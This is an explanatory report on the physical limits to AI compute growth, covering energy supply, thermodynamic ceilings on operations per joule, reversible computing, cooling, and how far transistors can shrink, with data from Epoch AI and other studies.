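# Physical limits on compute growth: energy, atoms and the speed of light

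## What compute growth is made of, and what a physical limit can stop

The laws of nature limit how much calculation machines can do and how quickly that amount can rise. "Compute" is the AI field's word for calculating capacity, and developers have improved AI systems largely by using more of it. According to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research organisation Epoch AI, the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold every year since 2020, or roughly 10,000-fold in total.

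Compute requires machines and electricity, so it cannot grow at that pace forever. Money, regulation or diminishing returns may well end the growth before physics does, but the physical limits apply whatever people decide. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough note from a group that studies the transition to advanced AI, sets the human constraints aside because the physical ones are easier to analyse.

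### Units

Compute is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic step such as one multiplication. A chip's speed is rated in FLOP per second (FLOP/s), while a training run, the process in which a model learns from data, is measured by the total FLOP it uses. Analysts often use Nvidia's H100 chip as a yardstick. Its peak rate is 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* uses to define an "H100-equivalent". The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for the model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. A hundred thousand H100s working at 40% of their 8-bit peak would take about 73 days to do that many operations.

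An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, and a doubling time is the time a growing quantity takes to double. Growth of 5 times a year is log10(5) = 0.70 orders of magnitude a year. The continuous growth rate r is ln(5) = 1.61 per year, so the doubling time is ln(2)/r = 0.693/1.61 = 0.43 years, or 5.2 months.

### The growth identity

Four factors determine how much AI computation the world performs each second:

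AI compute per second = energy supply × share given to AI chips × FLOP per joule × utilisation

Energy supply here is a rate, measured in joules per second (watts). The share is the fraction of that supply which reaches AI hardware. FLOP per joule is the efficiency of the hardware at its peak rate, and utilisation is the fraction of that peak rate the chips reach in practice. The units agree because joules per second times FLOP per joule gives FLOP per second, and the other two factors are plain fractions. The identity does not measure what the operations achieve, and better software can raise AI capability without new hardware.

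*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers 500 large AI machines that began operating between 2019 and 2025. The largest in March 2025 was xAI's Colossus, which needed about 300 megawatts and had a peak of 2.0 × 10^20 FLOP/s on 16-bit numbers. That is about 6.7 × 10^11 FLOP per joule, counting the energy used for cooling and power conversion. At 40% utilisation, which Pilz and colleagues assume for training runs, Colossus would deliver 8 × 10^19 FLOP/s.

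Because the four factors multiply, their growth rates add. Taking logarithms of both sides turns the product into a sum, and the growth rate of compute is then

g(compute) = g(energy supply) + g(share) + g(FLOP per joule) + g(utilisation)

where each g is a continuous rate per year. Orders of magnitude per year add in the same way, while yearly growth factors multiply.

The measurements roughly bear this out. In the leading clusters, power grew by a factor of 2.0 a year and peak FLOP/s per watt by 1.34. As continuous rates these are 0.69 and 0.29, which sum to 0.99, or a factor of 2.7 a year. Pilz and colleagues measured growth in peak performance of 2.5 a year. The small gap is no puzzle, since they fitted each trend separately and each has its own margin of error. (Utilisation drops out because the figures are for peak performance, and the share drops out because the power is that of the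 AI clusters alone.)

OpenAI's compute growth splits between power and efficiency in a similar way. The company has disclosed that its data-centre capacity was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing capacity rose from about 100,000 to 1.7 million H100-equivalents over the same two years. Power therefore grew about 3.1-fold a year and compute about 4.1-fold, which leaves a factor of about 1.3 for efficiency. This is weaker confirmation than it looks, because Epoch AI calculated the compute from the power figures and Nvidia's chip specifications.

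In both cases most of the growth came from using more power. If efficiency had stayed constant while the leading clusters kept doubling their power each year, their performance would have doubled every twelve months instead of every nine.

### Measured trends

Pilz and colleagues' data end in early 2025. For the period after that, Epoch AI estimates the capacity of individual data centres from satellite images, permits and company statements. It also estimates how many AI chips the main designers have produced, and in October 2026 it published a growth rate for the computing power of new chips. Brackets in the table give 90% intervals, except for the largest data centre, where the range is only illustrative.

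| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, leading language models | 5× (4–6×) | 5.2 months | since 2020 | Epoch AI |
| Peak performance, leading AI clusters | 2.5× (2.4–2.7×) | 9 months | 2019–2025 | Pilz and colleagues |
| Power needed by the same clusters | 2.0× (1.6–2.2×) | 12 months | 2019–2025 | Pilz and colleagues |
| Peak FLOP/s per watt, same clusters | 1.34× (1.25–1.43×) | 28 months | 2019–2025 | Pilz and colleagues |
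| Largest single data centre | 3.3× (2.3–5.1×) | 7 months | since August 2024 | Epoch AI |
| All AI computing capacity | 3.3× | 7 months | since 2022 | Epoch AI |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5× | 9 months | since 2024 | Epoch AI |

Training compute has grown much faster than the clusters, partly because training runs have become longer, by a factor of 1.4 a year. Companies' own machines also grew faster than the public ones, by a factor of 3.0 a year when one counts each chip in its fastest number format. The product of these two rates is 4.2, the same as the yearly growth in training compute that Pilz and colleagues cite for 2018 to 2024. The growth in run length is a poor basis for extrapolation, because at 1.4 times a year a three-month run would become a seven-year run within a decade. The rows on clusters and chips are a better guide to physical growth.

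The last two rows differ because one covers the total stock of AI computing power and the other covers sales. Sales grew about sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, which raises the stock's average growth since 2022. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock's growth rate will approach the same figure. This seems to be happening, since a November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the growth of computing capacity over a year at 2.6-fold. Sales growth may have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI does not find the slowdown statistically significant and suggests that it may reflect a lull between two generations of Nvidia chips.

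Single sites grow in jumps. The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the capacity of about 1.5 million H100s. Epoch AI expects no site to be meaningfully larger until the second half of 2027, then a return to the trend around the turn of the year as two bigger sites open. All these estimates rest on partial data. The dataset of Pilz and colleagues covers perhaps 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity and Epoch AI's data-centre set about 26%, although both are designed to include the largest machines.

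If the cluster trends continue until June 2030, they will lead to a machine with two million chips that needs 9 gigawatts of power, about the output of nine nuclear reactors and more than any existing industrial facility uses. Pilz and colleagues think companies can probably find the chips and the money, and that power is more likely to be the obstacle. Developers could get around it for a while by spreading one training run over several sites, which would reduce the power needed at each site but not the total.

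### Ceilings and rate limits

Physics can restrain growth in two ways, and forecasts go wrong when they confuse them.

A ceiling is the highest level a quantity can ever reach. Utilisation is the clearest example, because it cannot exceed 100%. A cluster that runs at 40% of its peak can become at most 2.5 times as productive through better utilisation, a gain of 0.4 orders of magnitude.

A rate limit is the fastest a quantity can grow, however far it is from its ceiling. Suppose a factory needs six months to build a copy of itself. One factory can become four in a year and 1,024 in five years. This example has no maximum number of factories, but no amount of money can produce four of them in the first six months.

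The time left before growth reaches a ceiling is the remaining room divided by the growth rate, with both measured on a logarithmic scale. It is often shorter than people expect. In March 2025 Forethought put AI's share of world electricity at 0.1–0.3% and guessed that it could rise about a hundredfold, to 10–30%. If AI's power use doubled every year while total supply stayed constant, that rise would take 6.6 years, and a guess that was wrong by a factor of ten would move the date by only 3.3 years. By July 2026 AI computing was drawing tens of gigawatts, comparable to New York state, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. World electricity output averages very roughly 3,500 gigawatts, so AI's share has probably already risen to somewhere near 1%.

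Both kinds of limit apply to energy supply. The sunlight that falls on the Earth sets a ceiling on solar power, and the time it takes to build panels is a rate limit.

### The argument from physical production

Put together, the identity and the two kinds of limit give an argument about where compute growth must end up:

1. FLOP per joule has a ceiling, because ordinary computing has to release some heat.
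2. The share of energy that goes to AI cannot pass 100%, and neither can utilisation.
3. Once these factors have stopped rising, compute can grow only if people or machines build more power supply and more chips to use it.
4. Building machines takes time and energy, and the factories that do it are themselves machines that something has to build.
5. Compute can therefore grow, from then on, no faster than physical production grows.

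The first premise rests on thermodynamics. The one known way around it is reversible computing, which would avoid erasing information and could in principle release less heat than ordinary logic must. Even that would only postpone the conclusion unless it let efficiency rise forever. The second premise is arithmetic. The third is stricter than the identity suggests, because computing needs both chips and electricity. Power plants, chip factories and data centres all have to grow, and compute can grow only as fast as the slowest of them.

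The argument also holds if compute growth slows gradually. As each factor nears its ceiling, its growth rate falls toward zero, and the remaining growth comes from the other factors.

AI companies may soon illustrate the second and third premises on a small scale. Anthropic and OpenAI together used perhaps 15–20% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and their use has been growing faster than the total. In a deliberately naive case from Epoch AI, the two start at 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world's stock triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that they can grow only as fast as the industry makes chips. For them to keep quadrupling their compute, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, from a base of perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if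 AI has by then begun to speed up the whole economy. This limit is economic and could be overcome. The limit on a share of all energy is harder to overcome, but the arithmetic is the same.

It is unclear when efficiency gains will end, because that depends on how much room each factor has left and how fast the world uses it up. It is also unclear how fast physical production can grow, and estimates differ widely. A series by the physicist Damon Binder, which Forethought summarises, estimates that the economy would double roughly once a year if machines supplied all the labour. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* argues that physical labour could ultimately double in days or weeks. If Binder's figure is about right, compute growth would slow modestly from its present doubling time of seven to nine months once efficiency gains end. If production can double in weeks, compute could grow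 much faster than it does today, until energy runs short.

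## How much more computation a joule can yield

The leading AI clusters have become about a third more efficient each year, but thermodynamics limits how efficient they can become. The maximum number of operations per joule is the reciprocal of the least energy, in joules, that a chip must turn into heat for each operation. A chip carries out an operation by switching transistors and charging the wires between them, so estimating this minimum requires the energy of one switch, the number of switches per operation and the energy that goes into the wires.

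### The Landauer limit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing information must release heat. Erasing a bit means setting it to a standard value, such as 0, whatever it held before.

A box with a single gas molecule in it can serve as a one-bit memory. The molecule is in the left half for 0 and in the right half for 1, with a partition between them. To erase the bit, one removes the partition and pushes the molecule into the left half with a piston. At temperature T the molecule exerts a pressure of k_B T/V, where V is the volume and k_B is the Boltzmann constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. The work needed to halve the volume is the integral of that pressure:

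W = k_B T × (ln V − ln(V/2)) = k_B T ln 2

The molecule has the same thermal energy at the end as at the start, so all of this work leaves the box as heat. At 300 K, roughly room temperature, this heat is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules.

The limit holds for any device because erasing a bit turns two possible states into one. This lowers the device's entropy by k_B ln 2, and the second law of thermodynamics requires the entropy of the surroundings to rise by at least as much. An experiment confirmed the limit in 2012, according to American Scientist's *Computers That Can Run Backwards* (2017).

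A working switch needs 10 to 100 times more energy than the Landauer limit, because thermal motion jostles the electrons that hold a bit. If an energy barrier of height E keeps the bit in place, the chance that a random jolt carries it over is about e^(−E/k_B T) per attempt. With a barrier at the Landauer limit, k_B T ln 2, that chance is one half, so the bit would be useless. Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion transistors and a clock that ticks 1.83 billion times a second, which gives about 1.5 × 10^20 opportunities for an error every second. Keeping the expected number of errors to one a year would require a barrier of about 64 k_B T, or 2.6 × 10^-19 joules, which is about 90 times the Landauer limit. That figure falls within the range given in slides from Sandia National Laboratories, which say thermal noise begins to disturb the smallest transistors when the energy on their gates drops below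 1–2 electronvolts, or 1.6–3.2 × 10^-19 joules.

A bit could in principle keep its signal energy as a safety margin without wasting it. However, ordinary logic typically loses about all of that energy each time it overwrites a previous output, as Frank's *Introduction to Reversible Computing* explains.

### Transistors

*Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) gives the most detailed public estimate of the ceiling on computation per joule. CMOS is the transistor technology in nearly all present chips. The estimate assumes normal operating temperatures and logic that discards its signal energy. It counts operations on 4-bit numbers (FP4), because shorter numbers take less energy and AI models work fairly well with them.

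Ho and colleagues allow 3 × 10^-20 to 10^-18 joules per switch, slightly more than the range in earlier studies. They give the Landauer limit at 300 K as 4 × 10^-21 joules, which is k_B T without the factor ln 2. The omission does not change their result, because their range is far wider than the discrepancy.

The estimate of the number of switches starts from a circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers. The circuit has 16 AND gates (96 transistors), 8 full adders (224) and 4 half adders (48). The total of 368 is reduced to 300 because designers can usually save a few transistors by optimising the whole circuit. In a typical chip, only about a tenth of the transistors switch in any clock cycle, so the favourable case is 30 switches per operation. In the unfavourable case, nearly all 300 transistors switch, and control circuits increase the number tenfold, to 3,000.

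The allowance for control circuits seems reasonable when compared with the H100. Multiplying the chip's transistor count by its clock rate and dividing by its 16-bit arithmetic rate gives 148,000 transistors per operation. Even if only a third of them serve 16-bit arithmetic, that leaves about 49,000, roughly ten times the 4,800 a bare 16-bit multiplier would need.

Multiplying the energy per switch by the number of switches per operation gives between 9 × 10^-19 and 3 × 10^-15 joules per operation. The transistors alone would therefore allow between 3.3 × 10^14 and 1.1 × 10^18 FLOP per joule.

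### Wires

A wire holds electric charge, and a chip has to fill and drain it to send signals. Filling a wire of capacitance C to a voltage V turns ½CV² into heat, and draining it releases the same amount again, so a full cycle costs CV². For a whole operation the energy is

E(wires) = capacitance per metre × length of each wire × number of wires × V²

Wires probably now use more energy than transistors, because miniaturisation reduces the energy used by wires less than that used by transistors. When engineers halve a transistor's dimensions, the energy it uses falls to about a quarter. A wire's capacitance per unit of length hardly changes with scale, and it stayed near 2 picofarads per centimetre from 2007 to 2022. Halving a wire's length therefore only halves the energy it uses, and a wire that crosses the whole chip uses as much energy as before when the transistors under it shrink. The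 total length of wire has also grown to kilometres per chip. Ho and colleagues cite a 2004 study in which wires already accounted for about half of the switching energy, and they think wires now probably account for most of it.

Moving data farther takes much more energy. Ho and colleagues estimate that a 16-bit operation takes about 0.15 picojoules, sending one bit across a chip takes 0.6, and reading one bit from external memory takes about 5. Fetching a 16-bit number from external memory therefore takes as much energy as roughly 500 operations. Chips can be efficient only if they reuse each number many times before fetching another.

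To estimate the ceiling, Ho and colleagues consider only the short wires inside the arithmetic unit. They infer from the H100's power consumption that it has about 240 nanometres of wire per transistor, five times the spacing of transistor gates in its generation. Assuming this ratio persists and the smallest possible gate spacing is 2.5 to 38 nanometres, they estimate 12.5 to 190 nanometres of wire per transistor.

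Voltage matters most, because the energy depends on its square. Today's chips run at about 0.7 volts. The theoretical minimum is 0.036 volts, but at that voltage a transistor would pass only about four times as much current when on as when off. Correcting the resulting errors would probably use up the energy saved. Ho and colleagues settle on 0.1 to 0.6 volts.

| Quantity | Favourable | Unfavourable |
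|---|---|---|
| Energy per transistor switch | 3 × 10^-20 J | 10^-18 J |
| Switches per 4-bit operation | 30 | 3,000 |
| Wire capacitance per metre | 2 × 10^-11 F | 2 × 10^-10 F |
| Length of each wire | 12.5 nm | 190 nm |
| Wires charged per operation | 30 | 3,000 |
| Supply voltage | 0.1 V | 0.6 V |

The paper states that the wires would allow 1.5 × 10^13 to 1.3 × 10^18 FLOP per joule, but those numbers follow from the table only if the voltage is not squared. Squaring it gives 2.4 × 10^13 to 1.3 × 10^19. The mistake does not seem to have affected the final estimate, because the combined average the paper reports is higher than about 3.6 × 10^15, the maximum possible without the square.

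### The combined ceiling

Transistors also leak current when idle. With older designs, 80 billion transistors would have wasted about 520 watts this way, but the fin-shaped transistors that manufacturers adopted in the 2010s cut this to about 0.01 watts. Ho and colleagues therefore leave leakage out of the model, though they note that it could matter again at very low voltages.

They then draw values at random from the ranges in the table, treating each order of magnitude within a range as equally likely, and add the transistor and wire energies. The geometric mean of the results is 4.7 × 10^15 FP4 operations per joule. The standard deviation is 0.7 orders of magnitude, so the true ceiling could easily be five times higher or lower.

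Wires use a smaller share of the energy at this ceiling than in present chips. If every quantity is at the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale, transistors and wires each use about 5 × 10^-17 joules per operation. The shares are equal partly because the model leaves out the long wires to memory, so it underestimates the energy any real workload would need.

Ho and colleagues convert the ceiling to 16-bit operations to compare it with the H100. In the simplest method of multiplying two numbers, the number of steps is proportional to the square of their length, so a 16-bit operation needs about 16 times the energy of a 4-bit one. This lowers the ceiling to 2.9 × 10^14 operations per joule. The H100 performs 1.4 × 10^12 per joule, so there is room for about a 207-fold improvement.

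### The efficiency of present chips

NVIDIA rates Rubin, its newest graphics processor (GPU), at 35 × 10^15 operations a second in the 4-bit format FP4. Its power has risen from 1.8 to 2.3 kilowatts, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct*. Dividing the rate by the higher power gives 1.5 × 10^13 FP4 operations per joule. The table shows the same calculation for other formats and for two earlier chips, using the maker's peak rates and maximum power.

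| | Maximum power | 16-bit FLOP/J | 8-bit FLOP/J | 4-bit FLOP/J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (2022) | 700 W | 1.4 × 10^12 | 2.9 × 10^12 | – |
| Blackwell Ultra (2025) | 1,400 W | 1.8 × 10^12 | 3.6 × 10^12 | 1.1 × 10^13 |
| Rubin (2026) | 2,300 W | 1.7 × 10^12 | 7.6 × 10^12 | 1.5 × 10^13 |
| Estimated ceiling | – | 2.9 × 10^14 | 1.2 × 10^15 | 4.7 × 10^15 |
| Ceiling divided by Rubin | – | 170 | 150 | 310 |

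Computation per joule could thus still rise by a factor of 150 to 310, depending on the number format. The factor varies because real chips do not follow the square rule exactly. Rubin is about nine times as fast with 4-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, while the rule predicts 16 times.

A complete system performs somewhat fewer operations per joule than the GPU alone. NVIDIA gives a design power of 227 kilowatts for a rack of 72 Rubin chips, including processors and network equipment. At that power, the rack delivers 1.1 × 10^13 FP4 operations per joule. NVIDIA also advertises a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 of these chips, which works out to 1.4 × 10^13 operations per joule. That figure seems high, since 40,000 chips would need about 126 megawatts at the rack's design power. The site relies on software that shifts power between racks, and it probably could not run every chip at its peak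 rate at once.

Comparisons of this kind often go wrong because they mix number formats. Dividing the 4-bit ceiling by the H100's 16-bit efficiency, for example, gives a headroom of about 3,400 times instead of 207. That error of a factor of 16 equals four doublings, or about eleven years of progress at the pace Ho and colleagues cite.

Manufacturers' comparisons can mislead in the same way. NVIDIA advertises Blackwell Ultra as 7.5 times as fast as the H100, but this compares the new chip's 4-bit rate with the old chip's 8-bit rate. When both use 8-bit numbers, the new chip is 2.5 times as fast and uses twice the power, so it does only 1.25 times as much computation per joule. "Sparse" ratings can also mislead, since they count operations that the chip skips because one of the numbers is zero. Rubin's sparse 4-bit rating is 50 × 10^15 operations a second, compared with the 35 × 10^15 used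 here.

### How many years the headroom lasts

A 200-fold improvement is log2(200) = 7.6 doublings. Ho and colleagues cite a doubling time of 2.7 years for GPU efficiency. At that rate, GPUs would reach the ceiling about 21 years after 2023, in 2044. The ceiling is uncertain by 2.3 doublings, which could move that date about six years either way.

Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives a somewhat faster pace. At 40% a year, efficiency doubles every two years and the same headroom lasts about 16 years. Epoch AI's overview, *AI energy use*, still gives roughly 40%.

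Whether the pace has held depends on the number format. With 8-bit numbers, efficiency rose 2.7-fold between the H100, released in late 2022, and Rubin, which began shipping in August 2026. That is a doubling time of about 2.7 years, the pace Ho and colleagues assumed. With 16-bit numbers, efficiency rose 1.23-fold, a doubling time of about 13 years. Rubin is less efficient in this format than Meta's MTIA chip, for which Epoch AI listed 2.1 × 10^12 operations per joule in 2024.

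The 16-bit figures lend some support to AI researcher Tim Dettmers's claim that GPUs have stopped improving. But they probably exaggerate the slowdown, because NVIDIA now designs its chips mainly for shorter numbers and gives 16-bit arithmetic a smaller part of each chip. Any AI model that can use shorter numbers does benefit from them. These gains will end soon, though, because two more halvings would reduce a 4-bit number to a single bit.

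After that, efficiency gains will have to come from better transistors, wires and layouts. If these double efficiency every five years, a 200-fold gain would take 38 years instead of 21. Efficiency would reach its ceiling later, but until then it would add only about 15% a year to compute growth.

Prices give chip designers a reason to care more about speed than energy. Ho and colleagues note that an H100 sold for $30,000 in August 2023, while the electricity to run it at full power for five years would cost about $3,000. If chips become much cheaper, electricity will make up a larger share of the cost, and the ceiling on FLOP per joule will limit how much computation a given budget can buy.

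### Reversible computing

The ceiling applies only to chips that discard their signal energy. Reversible computing avoids it by not erasing information and by recovering the electrical energy of its signals.

An ordinary adder turns 3 and 5 into 8 and discards the inputs. Nobody can tell from the 8 alone whether they were 3 and 5 or 2 and 6. A reversible adder also keeps the 3, so a second circuit can recover the 5. In a long calculation, these leftover numbers would soon fill the memory. Charles Bennett, also at IBM, solved this problem in 1973. As Works in Progress describes it, his machine computes the answer, copies it and then runs the calculation backwards, which returns the memory to its original state. This takes about twice as many steps and enough memory to hold the leftovers in the meantime.

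Recovering the signal energy requires gradual changes in voltage. Suppose a circuit charges a wire of capacitance C through a resistance R with a steady current over a time t. The current is CV/t, so the heat is

(CV/t)² × R × t = CV² × (RC/t)

Charging a wire suddenly wastes ½CV² of energy, however long the clock cycle is. With gradual charging, doubling the charging time halves the heat, and the power supply can recover the energy left on the wire. Engineers call this adiabatic switching. Hannah Earley, a co-founder of the London company Vaire Computing, told FirstPrinciples that halving the clock speed cuts the energy to a quarter. This agrees with the relationship between charging time and heat if she meant energy per second, because the circuit also does half as many operations each second.

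Vaire has built the most advanced reversible chip so far, Ice River. In a test in August 2025 it used about 30% less energy than a conventional chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. Michael Frank, who works at Vaire, says it is the first chip to combine reversible logic with an energy-recycling power supply on the chip itself. According to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing*, a conventional circuit would have used 1.41 times as much energy as Ice River's adder and 1.77 times as much as its bank of capacitors, at a data rate of 500 megahertz. The adder figure amounts to a 29% saving, which matches the Science News report.

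A factor of 1.41 is about what ordinary chips gain in a year at Epoch AI's rate, and it comes from very simple logic on an old 22-nanometre process. Earley told eeNews Europe that Vaire had put most of its effort into the power supply and that its second chip would aim for competitive power, performance and area. The company hopes to have a commercially competitive product by 2027 or 2028. FirstPrinciples mentions theoretical estimates of savings of up to 4,000 times, but no measurement comes close to that.

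*Evaluating Positive Feedback Adiabatic Logic in 16nm FinFET with a Realistic Power-Clock* (2026) simulates a small multiplier and a comparator built from more modern transistors and finds three energy losses that slower switching does not remove. The transistors need a minimum voltage before they conduct, the circuit recharges its output unnecessarily, and more complex logic adds losses of its own. Reversibility also adds overhead in the form of spare lines, unwanted outputs and backward steps. *RENESIS* (2026), a design tool that converts ordinary circuits into reversible ones, compares this overhead with the energy saved in each circuit.

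Quanta Magazine (2025) explains that reversible chips can make up for their low speed by sharing the work among more chips, because each gives off less heat. At present prices, the extra chips would cost far more than the electricity they saved. If a reversible chip cost as much as an H100 but ran at half the speed and used half the energy per operation, two of them would do the work of one H100 and save $1,500 of electricity over five years, but would require another $30,000 of hardware. Reversible computing makes economic sense only once energy is much scarcer relative to chips.

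### Cooling and optical links

The Landauer limit is proportional to temperature, so a colder computer can release less heat per erased bit. But a refrigerator has to pump that heat out. Even an ideal one that removes heat Q at a temperature T_c and releases it at T_h needs work of Q(T_h − T_c)/T_c, which brings the total energy to Q × T_h/T_c. For one erased bit this comes to

k_B T_c ln 2 × (T_h/T_c) = k_B T_h ln 2

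and the saving disappears completely. Real chips operate far above the limit, and cold can still help them because transistors switch more sharply and can use a lower voltage.

Refrigeration also adds to the energy use of superconducting circuits. *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (2026) presents a reversible design that recycles 29/30 of its energy from one clock cycle to the next. If such a circuit has to run at 4 K, even an ideal refrigerator would multiply its energy use by 75, which more than cancels the saving unless its signals are also much weaker. The design would make more sense in a machine that has to be cold anyway, such as a quantum computer.

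A computer in deep space could do without the refrigerator, but it would need a much larger radiator. A surface at 30 K emits 10,000 times less heat per square metre than one at 300 K, while each erasure releases only ten times less. The radiator would therefore need 1,000 times the area for the same rate of erasure.

Improving ordinary data-centre cooling can save little more energy. According to NVIDIA, for each watt that reaches the computers, a site with Blackwell chips draws 1.25 watts and a site with Vera Rubin systems draws 1.1. Perfect cooling and power delivery would therefore save at most another 9% of the power a Vera Rubin site draws.

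Optical links replace long wires with light. A light signal does not have to charge the whole length of its path, so the energy it needs depends little on distance. But the chip must convert each bit to light and back, and the components that do this are at least as large as the wavelength of light, which is hundreds of nanometres even inside silicon. Optical links can therefore replace the wires that run between chips or across one, but not those of 240 nanometres or less inside an arithmetic unit. Since Ho and colleagues count only these short wires, optical links would help real computers approach the ceiling but would not raise it.

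### Quantum limits

Quantum mechanics also limits the speed of computation. In 1998 Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved that a system with average energy E above its lowest possible level needs a time of at least h/4E to change into a fully distinguishable state, where h is Planck's constant, 6.63 × 10^-34 joule-seconds. In 2000 the physicist Seth Lloyd used this result to calculate that a one-kilogram computer could perform about 5 × 10^50 operations a second if it could use all the energy in its mass (E = mc², or 9 × 10^16 joules), though its matter would have to become radiation at around a billion degrees.

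The energy in this bound is the energy the system contains, which it need not release as heat. The bound is far too weak to affect ordinary chips. A transistor takes about 100 picoseconds to switch, and the Margolus–Levitin bound requires only 1.7 × 10^-24 joules for a change of that speed, about 1,700 times less than the Landauer limit. The two limits would be equal only if a switch took 58 femtoseconds, which corresponds to a clock nearly 10,000 times as fast as the H100's.

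## How small transistors can get, and how long it takes to place atoms

Smaller transistors add computing power in two ways. They use less energy each time they switch, and more of them fit on a silicon wafer, so a chip plant can produce more computing power without processing more wafers. This progress could stop if no smaller device works, or slow down if smaller devices take too long to make.

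For their efficiency ceiling, Ho and colleagues assume that neighbouring transistor gates can eventually be between 2.5 and 38 nanometres apart. In the newest chips, they are about 48 nanometres apart.

### Node names and real dimensions

Chip makers name each generation of manufacturing technology, or node, after a length. N2 stands for 2 nanometres and A14 for 14 ångströms, or 1.4 nanometres. *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* (Always Be Curious, 2026) explains that these names stopped matching physical dimensions years ago, so no part of an N2 transistor has to measure 2 nanometres.

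Three other measurements describe a chip better. Gate pitch is the distance between the centres of neighbouring gates, the electrodes that switch transistors on and off. Metal pitch is the distance between the centres of neighbouring wires, measured where the wires are narrowest. Cell height is the height of the standard blocks that engineers use to build logic circuits.

Atoms on the surface of a silicon wafer sit 0.384 nanometres apart, which gives a natural scale for these lengths.

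| Feature | Length | Silicon atoms across |
|---|---|---|
| Gate pitch, N2 | 48 nm | 125 |
| Gate pitch planned for about 2038 | 39 nm | 102 |
| Metal pitch, N2 | 22 nm | 57 |
| Gate length of an Intel test transistor | 6 nm | 16 |
| The "2 nanometres" in the name N2 | 2 nm | 5 |

Gate pitch multiplied by cell height gives the footprint of the basic unit of logic. At N2 that is 48 × 132 = 6,336 square nanometres, or about 43,000 surface atoms of silicon.

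### What fails first

A transistor carries current through a channel of silicon, and its gate stops the current by raising an energy barrier in the channel. If the channel is very short, the voltage at its far end lowers the barrier and the gate loses control of the current. For this reason, the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS), a forecast by industry and university engineers, projected that gate length would stop shrinking at about 12 nanometres. IRDS's *More Moore* (2020) put the limit for gate pitch, the distance from one gate to the next, at 38 nanometres. The gate takes up about 12 nanometres of that and the metal contact beside it about 14, which leaves roughly 6 on each side of the gate for insulation.

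Thinner channels give the gate more control. At a conference in December 2024, Intel presented silicon transistors with 6-nanometre gates, half the length at which the IRDS expected shrinking to end. According to Semiconductor Digest, thinning the channel below 4 nanometres brought little further benefit, and below 3 nanometres the rough surface of the silicon scattered electrons and slowed them. But Intel's gates were still 45 nanometres apart, and they take up so little of that distance that shortening them further would hardly make the chip denser.

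Electrons can also cross a barrier that they lack the energy to climb, an effect called tunnelling. The chance of crossing falls exponentially with the thickness d of the barrier:

probability ≈ e^(−2κd), with κ = √(2mφ)/ħ

Here m is the electron's effective mass in the material, φ is the barrier height and ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. With plausible values for silicon (a barrier of 0.3 electronvolts and an effective mass 0.2 times that of a free electron), the tunnelling probability is about 10^-13 at 12 nanometres, 3 × 10^-7 at 6 and 5 × 10^-4 at 3. Logic transistors usually need to cut their current by a factor of at least 10,000 when they switch off, so tunnelling becomes a serious problem below about 4 nanometres.

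Small irregularities matter more as devices shrink. Until recently, the channels in advanced chips were upright fins, which manufacturers cut using light and etching. Lammers reports that Victor Moroz of the software company Synopsys estimates the standard deviation of fin width at about 0.6 nanometres. Fins narrower than 3.5 nanometres risk collapse, so given this variation, designers could not safely aim for widths below about 5.5 nanometres. Newer nanosheet transistors have flat channels, which manufacturers grow as crystal layers. The thickness of these channels varies by less than 0.2 nanometres, not much more than one layer of atoms.

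Even perfectly shaped channels would differ from one another if their behaviour depended on impurities. A channel 6 nanometres long, 20 wide and 3 thick contains about 18,000 silicon atoms. If one atom in 5,000 were an impurity, channels would contain 3.6 impurities on average, with a standard deviation of 1.9. Manufacturers therefore leave modern channels nearly pure.

Copper wires conduct less well as they shrink, partly because the lining that keeps copper atoms from spreading into the chip cannot shrink in proportion. Suppose the lining is 2 nanometres thick on the sides and bottom of a wire that is twice as tall as it is wide. At a metal pitch of 22 nanometres, the wire is 11 nanometres wide and has 7 × 20 = 140 square nanometres of copper in its cross-section. At a pitch of 12 nanometres, it has 2 × 10 = 20. Resistance per unit of length therefore rises sevenfold, about twice the increase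 there would be without the lining, and electrons scattering off the walls raise it further. Partly for this reason, IRDS forecast that clock speeds would fall from 3.1 gigahertz in 2020 to 2.9 in 2034.

On-chip memory has already almost stopped shrinking. Each bit of static memory (SRAM) usually takes six transistors. TSMC, the largest contract chip maker, fits 38.1 million bits on a square millimetre at its N2 node, only 19% more than the 32 million at N5, which entered production about five years earlier. This particularly affects AI chips, because they use so much energy fetching data from distant memory.

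### The roadmaps to 2038

The most detailed recent plan comes from imec, a Belgian research institute that works with the main chip makers and their suppliers. The table lists the dates and dimensions from Tom's Hardware's *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038* (2026) and the density they imply.

| Node | Expected | Gate pitch | Cell height | Logic density relative to N2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
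| N2 | now | 48 nm | 132 nm | 1 |
| A14 | 2028 | 45 nm | 115 nm | 1.2 |
| A10 | 2030–31 | 42 nm | 98 nm | 1.5 |
| A7 | 2033 | 42 nm | 80 nm | 1.9 |
| A5 | 2035–36 | 42 nm | 64 nm | 2.4 |
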